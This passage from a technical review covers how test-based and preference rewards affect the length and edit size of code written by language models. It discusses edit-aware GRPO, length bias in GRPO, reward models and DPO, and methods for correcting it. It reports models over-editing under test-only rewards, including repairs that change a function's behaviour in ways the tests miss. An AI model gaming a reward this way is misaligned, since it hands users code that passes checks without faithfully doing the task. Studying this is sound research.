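| 7B, Verilog | Tests and edit size | 68.66% | 68.11% | 99% |
| 3B, Verilog | Before training | 45.91% | 34.08% | 74% |
| 3B, Verilog | Tests only | 47.90% | 18.55% | 39% |
| 3B, Verilog | Tests and edit size | 52.64% | 37.40% | 71% |

With tests as the only reward, the 7B model solved 3.5 percentage points more of the Python tasks, but its share of repairs that were both correct and minimal fell by 13 points. The smaller model's share hardly changed on Python because it solved many more tasks, which offset a drop from 63% to 43% in the proportion of its passing repairs that were minimal.

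These figures measure edit size, not code length, and a large edit can make a program shorter. In one published case, a function had to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, but the buggy version had swapped the two rounding directions. The model rewarded only for passing tests replaced all 17 non-blank lines with a nine-line function that still rounded negative halves the wrong way. The model trained with the edit-size reward corrected the two faulty lines. The over-edited program was the shorter one, so the experiment doesn't show that test-based rewards make programs longer.

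### Adding edit size to the reward

For the runs labelled "tests and edit size", the researchers kept the data, the number of steps and the training settings the same, and changed only the reward. They call the method edit-aware GRPO. For each group of eight repairs, it works as follows:

1. Run the tests. A failing repair scores 0.
2. Count the passes. If fewer than 80% of the repairs pass, every passing repair scores 1, as before.
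3. If at least 80% pass, work out how many standard deviations each passing repair's edit cost lies above or below the average for the passing repairs. A logistic function converts this number into a penalty P between 0 and 1.
4. Each passing repair scores 1 − 0.05 × P.

The threshold is there so that the model learns to repair programs before it learns to keep its repairs small. The comparison includes only correct repairs, so the model can't gain by leaving the bug in place.

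Even a maximum penalty of 0.05 can affect training, mainly when the tests don't separate the repairs. Suppose all eight repairs of a ten-line program pass, and four change one line while the other four change eight. The small edits are one standard deviation below the average edit size and score 0.987, while the large ones are one standard deviation above it and score 0.963. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, which turns these scores into +1 and −1. If the reward had counted only tests, all eight repairs would have scored 1 and the model would have learned nothing from the group. If one of the large edits had failed, the gap between small and large passing edits would have shrunk from 2 to about 0.07, because the failure would account for nearly all the variation in scores.

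Before edit-aware training, asking the 7B model for minimal changes raised its share of correct and minimal Python repairs from 60.67% to only 66.52%. Edit-aware training raised the share to 81.62%, with a pass@1 of 91.19%.

Edit-aware training hurt the 3B model on Python, most visibly in pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 was 86.48% before training, 88.43% after training on tests alone, and 81.09% after edit-aware training. The 81.09% is only two points above the model's pass@1, so its ten attempts at a task seem to have been nearly the same repair. A programmer who takes the first answer loses little, but a tool that tries ten repairs and keeps one that passes would solve about 12 fewer of the 164 tasks than with the model trained on tests alone. The 7B model showed no such loss, and the 3B model's pass@10 on Verilog improved.

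The strength of the penalty mattered more than the threshold. When Ke and colleagues dropped the threshold, the 7B model's results on Python hardly changed (90.73% and 81.74%). Making the penalty five times as strong lowered them to 88.78% and 77.93%.

The two training runs used the same buggy programs and the same reinforcement learning algorithm and differed only in the reward, so the difference between their edits is evidence that the reward caused it. Neither run used a rater or a reward model. Ke and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, but the differences are large and in the same direction for both models and both languages. Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast in their own training, with an excess edit of 0.189 under a correctness-only reward and 0.050 once the reward also penalised edits.

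Before this training, 30% of the 7B model's passing Python repairs were already larger than the reference fix, and the experiment doesn't show where that tendency came from.

### Why edits might grow under a reward that ignores them

The share of repairs that are both correct and minimal fell in three of the four cases in the table. The formula for the best solution in RLHF also applies when the reward is for passing tests, and it doesn't predict this fall. Under that formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), and every passing repair has the same reward r. A minimal repair that was twice as likely as a complete rewrite should therefore remain twice as likely. Passing repairs of both kinds should become more common as failing ones become rarer, so the share of all repairs that are correct and minimal should rise or stay the same.

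Ke and colleagues think the model learns to make large changes that may happen to produce a correct solution, without locating the fault. This could happen because changing one of a language model's answers also affects others, whereas the formula assumes each answer can be adjusted independently. If the model can solve some hard tasks only by rewriting the code, rewarding those successes may strengthen a general tendency to rewrite, which then appears on tasks where a one-line fix would be enough.

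A test across languages fits this explanation. When the researchers trained a model on Python with passing tests as the only reward and then gave it Verilog, its rate of correct and minimal repairs fell from 36.38% to 10.88%. Its pass@1 also fell, from 57.12% to 48.81%, so in Verilog the model rewrote more without solving more tasks.

Results from *PreciseCoder* are less clear. Zhan and colleagues call test-only rewards the root cause of over-editing. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a test-based reward on programs with single-line bugs, its average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines on the training tasks. But when they sampled 16 repairs of each program from the model before this training, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, at least on these simple bugs (a correlation of 0.13, and 0.14 for a 9-billion-parameter model).

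The results on programs outside the training data are also mixed:

| Model | Lines edited before training | Lines edited after | Needed lines before | Needed lines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.3 | 13.8 | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.7 | 11.9 | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 49.8% | 43.2% |

The share of edited lines that the repair required ("needed lines") fell for all three models, but the average edit became slightly smaller for two of them. The two measures may differ because a few enormous rewrites can dominate the average edit size.

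The models also became more likely to change programs that were already correct. The 4B model returned 30.6% of correct programs unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards. The larger models showed smaller drops. Every program in the training data contained a bug, so the models were never trained on cases where leaving the code alone was right.

*PreciseCoder* therefore supports a weaker claim than the one it makes. Test-based training made edits less precise, but the 4B model was already changing about 15 lines to fix one before that training began. The developer of these finished models had already put them through other training, so their large edits could have come from earlier test-based training, preference data or the code they had learned to imitate.

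### GRPO and long wrong answers

Test-based training can also lengthen answers because of how the training algorithm works, whatever the reward measures. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect to a division by length in GRPO.

The standardised score that GRPO gives each answer is called its advantage. If two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the original formula, however, GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer:

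weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

With answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the weights are:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

When two answers are both wrong and one is ten times as long as the other, dividing each token's weight by the length of its answer makes training discourage each token of the shorter one ten times as strongly. Training therefore pushes a model that can't yet solve a problem away from short failures more than from long ones. Among right answers, it favours short ones. Without the division, every token would have a weight of +1 or −1, whatever the length of the answer.

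Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with each version, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Answers grew longer under both versions as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter in later tests. The researchers conclude that GRPO's formula caused some of the growth that others had taken as a sign of developing reasoning ability. They also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it.

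The division's practical effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same bias but considers it minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It says low accuracy leads to longer answers and high accuracy to shorter ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with GRPO tended to write longer answers when it was wrong. That fits the predicted direction, but it may also be because harder problems call for longer attempts and produce more mistakes.

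GRPO's division by answer length probably doesn't explain the larger edits in *QiMeng-PRepair*. The paper prints the original GRPO formula, but its training settings list "token-mean", which normally means averaging over all tokens together, so each has the same weight. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens. If the setting is as listed, test-based training can enlarge edits even without that division.

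### Does longer reasoning produce longer code?

GRPO's formula uses the length of the whole response. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at far greater length than the answer. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before producing a correct function to find the two closest numbers in a list. The function took 12 lines and 103 tokens, or 1.4% of the response, so the response could have doubled in length without adding a line of code.

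Training can also change reasoning length and edit size separately. In *PreciseCoder*, the 9B model averaged 2,469 tokens of reasoning before training and 4,096 after training on tests alone, while its average edit shrank from 13.7 lines to 11.9. A version trained with a reward for precise edits reasoned for about as long, at 4,087 tokens, but changed only 3.0 lines, about a quarter as many. Both trained models were running into a limit of 4,096 tokens, so one of them might have reasoned for longer without it.

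In a review covering research up to October 2026, Kadam considers both GRPO's length effect and RLHF's length bias plausible contributors to verbose code, but says nobody had directly studied their effect on code quality. Kadam also knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. The claim about code quality needs some qualification for edits, because the training runs on program repair do connect a test-based reward to a measure of code quality. It still holds for GRPO's division by length, which Liu and colleagues tested only on mathematics.

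*How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models* (2025), by Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis software, comes closest to directly measuring the effect of reasoning. It compared the four reasoning settings of OpenAI's GPT-5 on more than 4,400 Java tasks, though the pass rates come from only 543 of them.

| Reasoning setting | Total lines of code | Pass@1 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 490,010 | 75.37% | $22 |
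| Low | 561,325 | 80.50% | $47 |
| Medium | 611,112 | 81.96% | $64 |
| High | 727,154 | 81.78% | $189 |

The high setting produced 48% more code than the minimal one. Some of the growth between minimal and medium may have been worthwhile, since the pass rate also rose by more than six points. Moving from medium to high added another 19% to the code without improving correctness. The cost rose to more than eight times its original level, much faster than the amount of code, so most of the additional output was probably reasoning.

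This is good evidence that one model writes more code when its user sets it to reason more. It is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes the extra code, because Sonar did not report the length of the reasoning for each task, and the setting may also change how thorough the model is. A more thorough model would both reason for longer and add more checks to its code. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of the training reward, since all four settings belong to the same product.

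Edits show no such consistent increase. Zhu and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on bugs that both versions had repaired. When the models were asked only to fix the code, reasoning slightly reduced unnecessary edits for most of them, though it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. When they were also asked to preserve the original code, reasoning made Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more faithful to it and DeepSeek V3.2 less so.

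## Can length be taken out of the reward without losing what raters value?

Preference pairs and reward models often favor longer answers, while test-based rewards do not. Length-controlled training tries to remove this bias from the pairs, the reward model, the finished scores, or DPO. In chat, the more successful methods shorten answers by about a fifth to a half, and AI judges rate the results at least as highly. But some of these methods make the reward model worse at predicting people's choices, and there is little evidence on code.

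### Comparing answers at equal length

Most of these studies use AI judges to check whether quality has dropped. A judge with length bias would mark down the shorter answers, so the evaluation also needs to correct for length.

The usual one comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval is a set of 805 requests on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the request, the model and the difference in length. Leaving out the request term for simplicity, it has the same form as the French arena's style control:

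P(model's answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + γ × d)))

Here m is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and d is how much longer its answer is. Setting d to zero and averaging over the requests gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are one unit longer than the baseline's, and γ is 0.3. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 gives a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

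*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that this correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's model rankings from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, so the closer agreement suggests that the AI judge had given length more weight than voters did. The correction uses the length of the whole response, so a model that replaced 200 words of explanation with 200 words of unneeded code would get the same adjustment.

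### Balancing the pairs

Singhal and colleagues' balancing method removes length bias from the preference data by discarding pairs. Suppose the two programs in each of 1,000 pairs differ by about 20 lines, and raters chose the longer program in 550 pairs. Discarding 100 of those 550 at random leaves 450 pairs in which raters chose the longer program and 450 in which they chose the shorter one, so a reward model can no longer predict the choice from length alone.

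Balancing ignores why the longer program won. Suppose the user had asked for input checks in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, so the longer program was the right choice, and raters split evenly on the other 900. These raters have no length bias. Randomly discarding 100 of the 550 pairs that the longer program won removes about 18 in which the user wanted checks and 82 ordinary ones. The shorter program then wins 55% of the remaining ordinary pairs, so balancing has created a bias towards short code that the raters didn't have.

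### Splitting the score in two

*ODIN* (2024) keeps all the pairs and changes the reward model instead. The model gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length, from two output layers ("heads") on the same network. Training works as follows:

1. Add the two scores, and fit the sum to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. In each batch of answers, calculate how strongly each score correlates with length.
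3. Add a second training loss, |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length. Its minimum is −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.
4. Discard the length score, and use only the quality score in reinforcement learning.

If raters choose the 23-line program over the 3-line one 55% of the time, its length and quality scores should add up to 0.20 points more than the shorter program's. If length alone explains this lead, the length score can account for all of it, and the quality score can be the same for both programs.

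The researchers trained language models under many settings and compared their win scores at the same response length. The two-head reward gave better results than an ordinary reward model, even one with a length penalty or a reward cap. Raising β also prevented excessive length, but it kept the model close to its starting point and lowered its win score.

A correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relationship between length and score. If scores rise with length up to a point and then fall, the correlation can be zero although length still matters. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* therefore learns the shape of the relationship first. It trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small second network to turn an answer's length alone into a number that correlates with the answer's score. The reward model then continues to train on the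 raters' choices, with an added loss for any correlation between its scores and the second network's output. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the second can pick up whatever length bias remains.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. Length similarly mattered much more among short answers in the French arena's votes.

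To test the result, the researchers used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs from conversations, then trained language models on the relabeled pairs with DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, answers averaged 174 tokens under the corrected reward model and 254 under the ordinary one. The length-controlled win rate against the model before DPO was 62.2% with the corrected reward model and 58.6% with the ordinary one. With Gemma-2-9B, the corrected reward model led to shorter answers (189 tokens compared with 267) and a higher win rate (59.5% compared with 57.4%).

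### Subtracting the length effect afterwards

A developer can also correct the scores without retraining the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of answers of about the same length:

corrected lead of A over B = (score of A − score of B) − (average score at A's length − average score at B's length)

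Suppose the 23-line answer scores 1.5 and the 3-line answer 1.0, while answers of those lengths average 1.2 and 0.9. Subtracting the average for each length reduces the longer answer's lead from 0.5 to 0.2. In practice, the researchers estimate these averages with a smooth curve, fitted at each length mostly to answers of similar length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

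The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. Where longer answers are better, it subtracts some of the reward they deserve, so the paper also offers a version that removes only part of the estimated length bonus.

They applied the correction to 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9.2. They then scored an existing collection of answers from two language models, each of which had answered about 60,000 requests five times, and trained each language model by DPO on its own highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The table shows the results with one of their reward models, including results for a simpler correction that subtracts 0.001 points per character.

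| Model and reward | Average answer, in characters | Length-controlled win rate | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before DPO | 1,967 | 23.9% | 62.7 |
| Original reward | 2,404 | 41.8% | 60.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 1,989 | 50.0% | 61.8 |
| Corrected reward | 1,867 | 51.4% | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before DPO | 1,521 | 47.0% | 63.7 |
| Original reward | 2,365 | 62.8% | 58.9 |
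| Fixed penalty | 1,491 | 67.5% | 60.5 |
| Corrected reward | 1,798 | 69.5% | 60.8 |

The fixed penalty also produces most of the improvement over the original reward, but it is harder to set because reward models use different scales. It had no effect on one reward model's ranking of language models and made another's worse. All three rewards lowered the average score on the eight benchmarks, none of which tests programming, though the two corrected rewards lowered it less.

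### Writing new pairs to isolate length

Kim and colleagues treat length bias as a causal problem. In ordinary preference pairs, length and content change together, so a reward model can't separate their effects on the rater's choice. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write pairs in which only one changes, starting from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. The model added or removed filler to produce variants with the same meaning but a different length, and removed or replaced details to produce variants with the same length but worse content.

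The first kind of variant serves as a test. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If changing only the lengths reverses its preference in more than half of the comparisons, Kim and colleagues classify the pair as length-biased. This happened in 47% of the pairs. They then add two kinds of pair to the training data:

- B is preferred to a version of A cut to B's length.
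- A is preferred to a version of A with worse content and the same length.

The label in the first pair comes from the reward model's comparison at equal length. No person confirmed that B was better, so the method can correct an error about length but might introduce one about content.

The corrected reward model was still weak. On human-labelled pairs in which the preferred answer was much shorter, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so it no longer strongly preferred longer answers but did no better than guessing. Its accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 51%. Even so, training with it produced a better language model. OpenLLaMA-3B's answers were 45% shorter than when it was trained with the original reward model, and its length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Without length control, its win rate rose less, from 28.5% to 32.6%.

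Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, keep the answer the same and change the request. They first showed that some reward models depend little on the request. When they replaced each request with an unrelated one, these models still preferred the same answer at least 85% of the time.

Their remedy gives the reward model comparisons that it can't settle by looking at the answer alone. If the 23-line program was the chosen answer, the method works as follows:

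1. Add a length limit to the request that the 23-line program breaks, such as "in at most 50 words". The program should score higher for the original request than for the one with the limit.
2. Take the rejected 3-line program, and add a limit that it meets. This program should score higher for the request with the limit than for the original.
3. Train the reward model on both comparisons, together with the original preference pairs.

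The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but now compares two requests, x and x′, for the same answer y:

P(x suits y better than x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x′, y) − r(x, y)))

Both sides contain the same program, so its length can't favour either, and the reward model has to read the limit and check whether the program meets it. Both kinds of comparison are necessary, because with the first alone, the reward model learned that any length limit should lower the score, even when the answer met it.

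Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, a two-head reward model and a new one. Answers were 44% shorter with the two-head model than with the ordinary one, and 54% shorter with the new one. The trained model beat its starting version in 40.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the ordinary reward, 45.0% with the two-head reward and 49.3% with the new one. The new method's extra comparisons roughly double the training data, and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

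New pairs of this kind could be more reliable for code than for prose. Kim and colleagues needed a classifier to check that a rewritten answer kept its meaning, but a developer who adds redundant lines to a program can run the tests to check that it behaves the same way.

### Why DPO needs its own correction

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Its equivalent of a score is

h = β × ln(p / p₀)

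where p is the trained model's probability of the whole answer and p₀ the starting model's. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term for each token, so small changes add up over a long answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes every token 1% more probable. For an answer of 40 tokens, h rises by about 0.04. For one of 240 tokens, it rises by about 0.24. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this kind of sensitivity belongs to the training method itself, whatever the raters preferred. Its modified version of DPO made outputs 10–40% shorter while improving performance.

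Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO made answers much longer than those in the preference data. In one set of conversations, the preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long. Park and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation beyond the training data, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for reward models.

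To correct it, they start from the RLHF objective and subtract α points for each token:

average reward − α × average length − β × KL

The best solution is now p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp((r(y) − αL(y))/β) / Z, where L(y) is the length of answer y. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + αL(y) + β ln Z

In the Bradley–Terry formula, Z cancels because both answers respond to the same request. This leaves ordinary DPO with one additional term:

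P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h_c − h_r + α(L_c − L_r))))

The subscripts c and r stand for the chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference for it, so training makes a smaller correction. Training makes a larger correction when the chosen answer is shorter.

The right value of α depends on how much the lengths differ. Suppose the 23-line program is 200 tokens longer than the 3-line one and raters choose it 55% of the time. With α at 0.001, the length term is 0.20, which accounts for the whole preference, so training does not change the odds between the two programs. With α at 0.01, one of the values Park and colleagues used for conversations, the term is 2.0, which corresponds to the longer program winning 88% of the time. Because it wins only 55%, training to the optimum with β at 0.1 would divide its odds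 against the shorter program by about 65 million. A setting that suits short conversational answers could therefore suppress every longer program, including those that need the extra lines.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on conversations and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Compared with ordinary DPO at the same β, adding the length term made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. DPO alone matched those lengths only at a high β of 0.5, which kept the model close to its starting point. Compared with those high-β runs, the length term improved win rates by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

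Later results are less consistent. When Cai and colleagues tried the same correction on four models, answers became shorter for the two already trained to follow instructions and longer for the two that were not. For Qwen2.5-7B without such training, average length was 517 with ordinary DPO, 583 with the correction, and 208 with their own method.

### What uniform suppression costs

All these methods risk removing a preference that raters were right to have. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) measured this by testing reward models separately on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The first four rows below show its results on WebGPT, and the last two the bias-fitting method's results on conversations.

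| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, ordinary | 80.6% | 35.8% | 62.2% |
| Vicuna-7B, balanced data | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| Vicuna-7B, two heads | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, adaptive | 69.5% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

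Balancing and the two-head method both made the reward model better at recognising good short answers, but reduced its overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues conclude that uniform suppression fails on requests that call for a long answer. Their evidence is weaker than their labels suggest, because they call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the longer answer won, and some of those wins may have come from length bias.

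When a reward model becomes less accurate at predicting raters' choices, the drop alone doesn't show whether it has lost a bias or lost something raters value. If two programs are equally good and raters choose the longer one 55% of the time, a model that always favours length is right 55% of the time. Successfully removing that bias should lower its accuracy to 50%. In the WebGPT test, raters seem to have preferred the longer answer in about 59% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked it would have been about as accurate as either of the uniformly corrected reward models.

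The language models trained with these rewards provide better evidence. Their answers averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward, 125 with balanced data and 206 with two heads. GPT-4o preferred the balanced model's answers to the ordinary model's in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 45%, so halving the length seems to have removed useful content. The two-head model nearly tied with the ordinary model, winning 28% of comparisons and losing 31%. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, that could account for part of both results, since Bu and colleagues didn't use length-controlled win rates.

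Their own method, the adaptive one in the table, lets the request decide how much length should count:

reward = quality score + w(request) × length score

A third output layer sets the weight w based on the request. The trained model's answers averaged 228 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred them to the ordinary model's in 37% of comparisons and rejected them in 28%. In a separate test on questions about academic life, cooking and law, the adaptive reward model relied more on length in the subjects where human ratings correlated more with length. In principle, a request for code that will handle data from strangers could get a different weight from a request for a quick calculation.

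Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward an answer's fit to the request instead of penalising length. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the request from the answer, and use the reconstruction error as an additional training signal for the reward model. The decoder favoured an original answer over a stylistically altered version of it 87.7% of the time. Adding the signal raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

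It is unclear whether this would discourage unneeded code. The 23-line class still clearly averages numbers above a cutoff, so a decoder might recover the request from it as easily as from the three-line function.

The two-head method's results also depend heavily on the experiment. It improved quality in Cai and colleagues' test and roughly preserved it in Bu and colleagues'. In Kim and colleagues' version, it halved the length but reduced the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%. All three groups compared it with a competing method of their own, using different models and data.

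### How much of this concerns code?

Only balancing, the two-head method and the adaptive method have separate results on data close to programming. Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT and tested them on Stack, a dataset of Stack Exchange votes on technical answers. The ordinary reward model agreed with the votes 60.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 54.2% with balanced data, 54.4% with the two-head method and 59.1% with the adaptive method.

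Even the adaptive method therefore lost some accuracy on technical answers, although it gained on WebGPT. This loss doesn't show that technical answers need to be long, because Bu and colleagues' reward models had learned how to treat length from general questions. When Singhal and colleagues balanced Stack itself, they got answers that were shorter and better liked.

The evidence for the other methods is thinner:

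| Method | Evidence on code |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc calibration | Programming questions within RewardBench, as part of an overall score |
| Counterfactual pairs | Programming questions within RewardBench, as part of a reasoning score |
| Bias fitting | No separate result |
| Response-conditioned pairs | No separate result |
| Length term in DPO | No separate result; the main tests used conversations and summaries |

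All these studies, including those of balancing and the two-head method, report the length of whole answers and don't give code length separately. A model that dropped its discussion of the 23-line class but left the class unchanged would therefore look like a success under any of these measures.

Post-hoc calibration would be the easiest method to adapt, because it needs only a number for each answer. Huang and colleagues also used it with a count of headings, lists and bold text, which improved accuracy on RewardBench by 1.9 points on average. A developer could use the number of lines of code instead, but the correction would still treat necessary and unnecessary lines alike.

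### When another preference takes over

Even a perfect correction for length removes only the preference for length, and other preferences can still favor longer code. Suppose a reward model gives the 23-line program 0.20 points for its length, 0.10 for visible input checks and 0.10 for docstrings, a total lead of 0.40 over the 3-line one. If the starting model writes each program half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model writes the longer one 98% of the time. Removing the points for length leaves a lead of 0.20, and the trained model still writes the longer program 88% of the time. The average length falls only from about 23 lines to 21. Headings and bold text in the explanation could keep their advantage in the same way.

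Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can also make other biases worse, an effect they call reward bias substitution. This happens because features of an answer tend to occur together. Short answers, for example, usually contain fewer qualifications, so a reward that favours short answers also favours confident ones. If the reward model already scores confident answers higher, the correction adds to that bias.

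The GRPO experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct described earlier tested this by subtracting up to 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. Each setting had four runs.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
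| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses by 17%, a small benefit for a 15-point loss in factual accuracy. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the harm to both. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

The experiment doesn't fully establish why the model became more confident. It may have dropped qualifications just to save tokens, and not because the reward model scores confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues also used a fixed penalty, so the result doesn't show that a two-head reward model or counterfactual pairs would have the same side effect. For code, the comparable danger is that short programs more often lack necessary lines, such as the check for an empty list.

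They also re-examined post-hoc calibration with five reward models and best-of-n selection. On AlpacaEval's requests, calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model chooses among answers to the same request, and within requests, the four newer reward models all ended up preferring shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

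Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training produces new answers, whose features may relate to one another differently than in the collection. In the proof, the same corrected reward model leads to different outcomes depending only on which language model is trained with it.

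They propose training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring both quality and a list of other features in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough of these measurements to show that a correction had worked without side effects. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For a model that writes programs, the list would also need code length, comments, input checks and pass@1.

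## Does penalising large edits shorten patches without breaking them?

A bug fix should change only what it needs to, so the existing program provides a standard for judging the fix's length. On small bugs, adding a penalty for edit size to a test-based reward has removed most unnecessary changes with no measurable loss of working fixes. The evidence is more mixed for patches to whole software projects, where shortening can repair some failing patches but also break working ones.

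### Bugs with a known minimal fix

Counting unnecessary changes requires knowing the smallest possible fix, so Zhu and colleagues made the bugs themselves. They took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark with reference solutions and tests, and made one or two small changes to each solution, such as turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one or swapping `min` for `max`. They kept a broken program only if it failed its tests. The minimal fix is then to undo those changes. Half of these fixes alter a single token and none touches more than two lines, in functions that average about ten lines.

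Their excess-edit score, described in the first section, is zero when a repair changes no more than the minimal fix. To check the score against human judgement, they had three programmers with five to ten years of experience compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where the programmers reached a clear majority, the score matched the majority's choice of which repair was easier to review in 94.8% of pairs, and which was more faithful to the original in 96.9%.

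A high score doesn't always mean the model made unnecessary changes. In a separate check of 100 working repairs with high scores, an annotator found unnecessary changes in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and couldn't decide on the other four.

Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to classify 530 working repairs by five leading models, all with an excess edit of at least 0.5. It labelled 64% as adding broad checks or fallbacks, 63% as solving the task again instead of fixing the faulty step, and 35% as changing the function's output or side effects in a way that the tests didn't catch.

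Simply asking for a smaller change helps the stronger models. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the average excess edit across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and pass@1 rose by 2.3 percentage points. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, for minimal changes to real Java programs. Its pass@1 rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the average edit in its working repairs grew slightly, from 143 to 149 characters.

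### When a working fix scores below a failure

Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 broken programs with one to ten bugs each. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model sampled 16 repairs of each program, and each repair received this reward:

failing repair: −0.2

passing repair: 0.1 − e, where e is the excess edit

The reward is 0.1 minus the excess edit for a passing repair and −0.2 for a failure, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a failure. Suppose a function of 100 tokens, about the median in the benchmark, has a bug that needs one token changed. If the model makes that change and also adds 44 tokens, or about four lines, the excess edit is 45/144 − 1/100, which is just over 0.30. The function now works, but the model gets slightly less reward than if it were still broken. GPT-5.4 without reasoning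 had an average excess edit of 0.33 on the benchmark, so its average working repair would also score below a failure.

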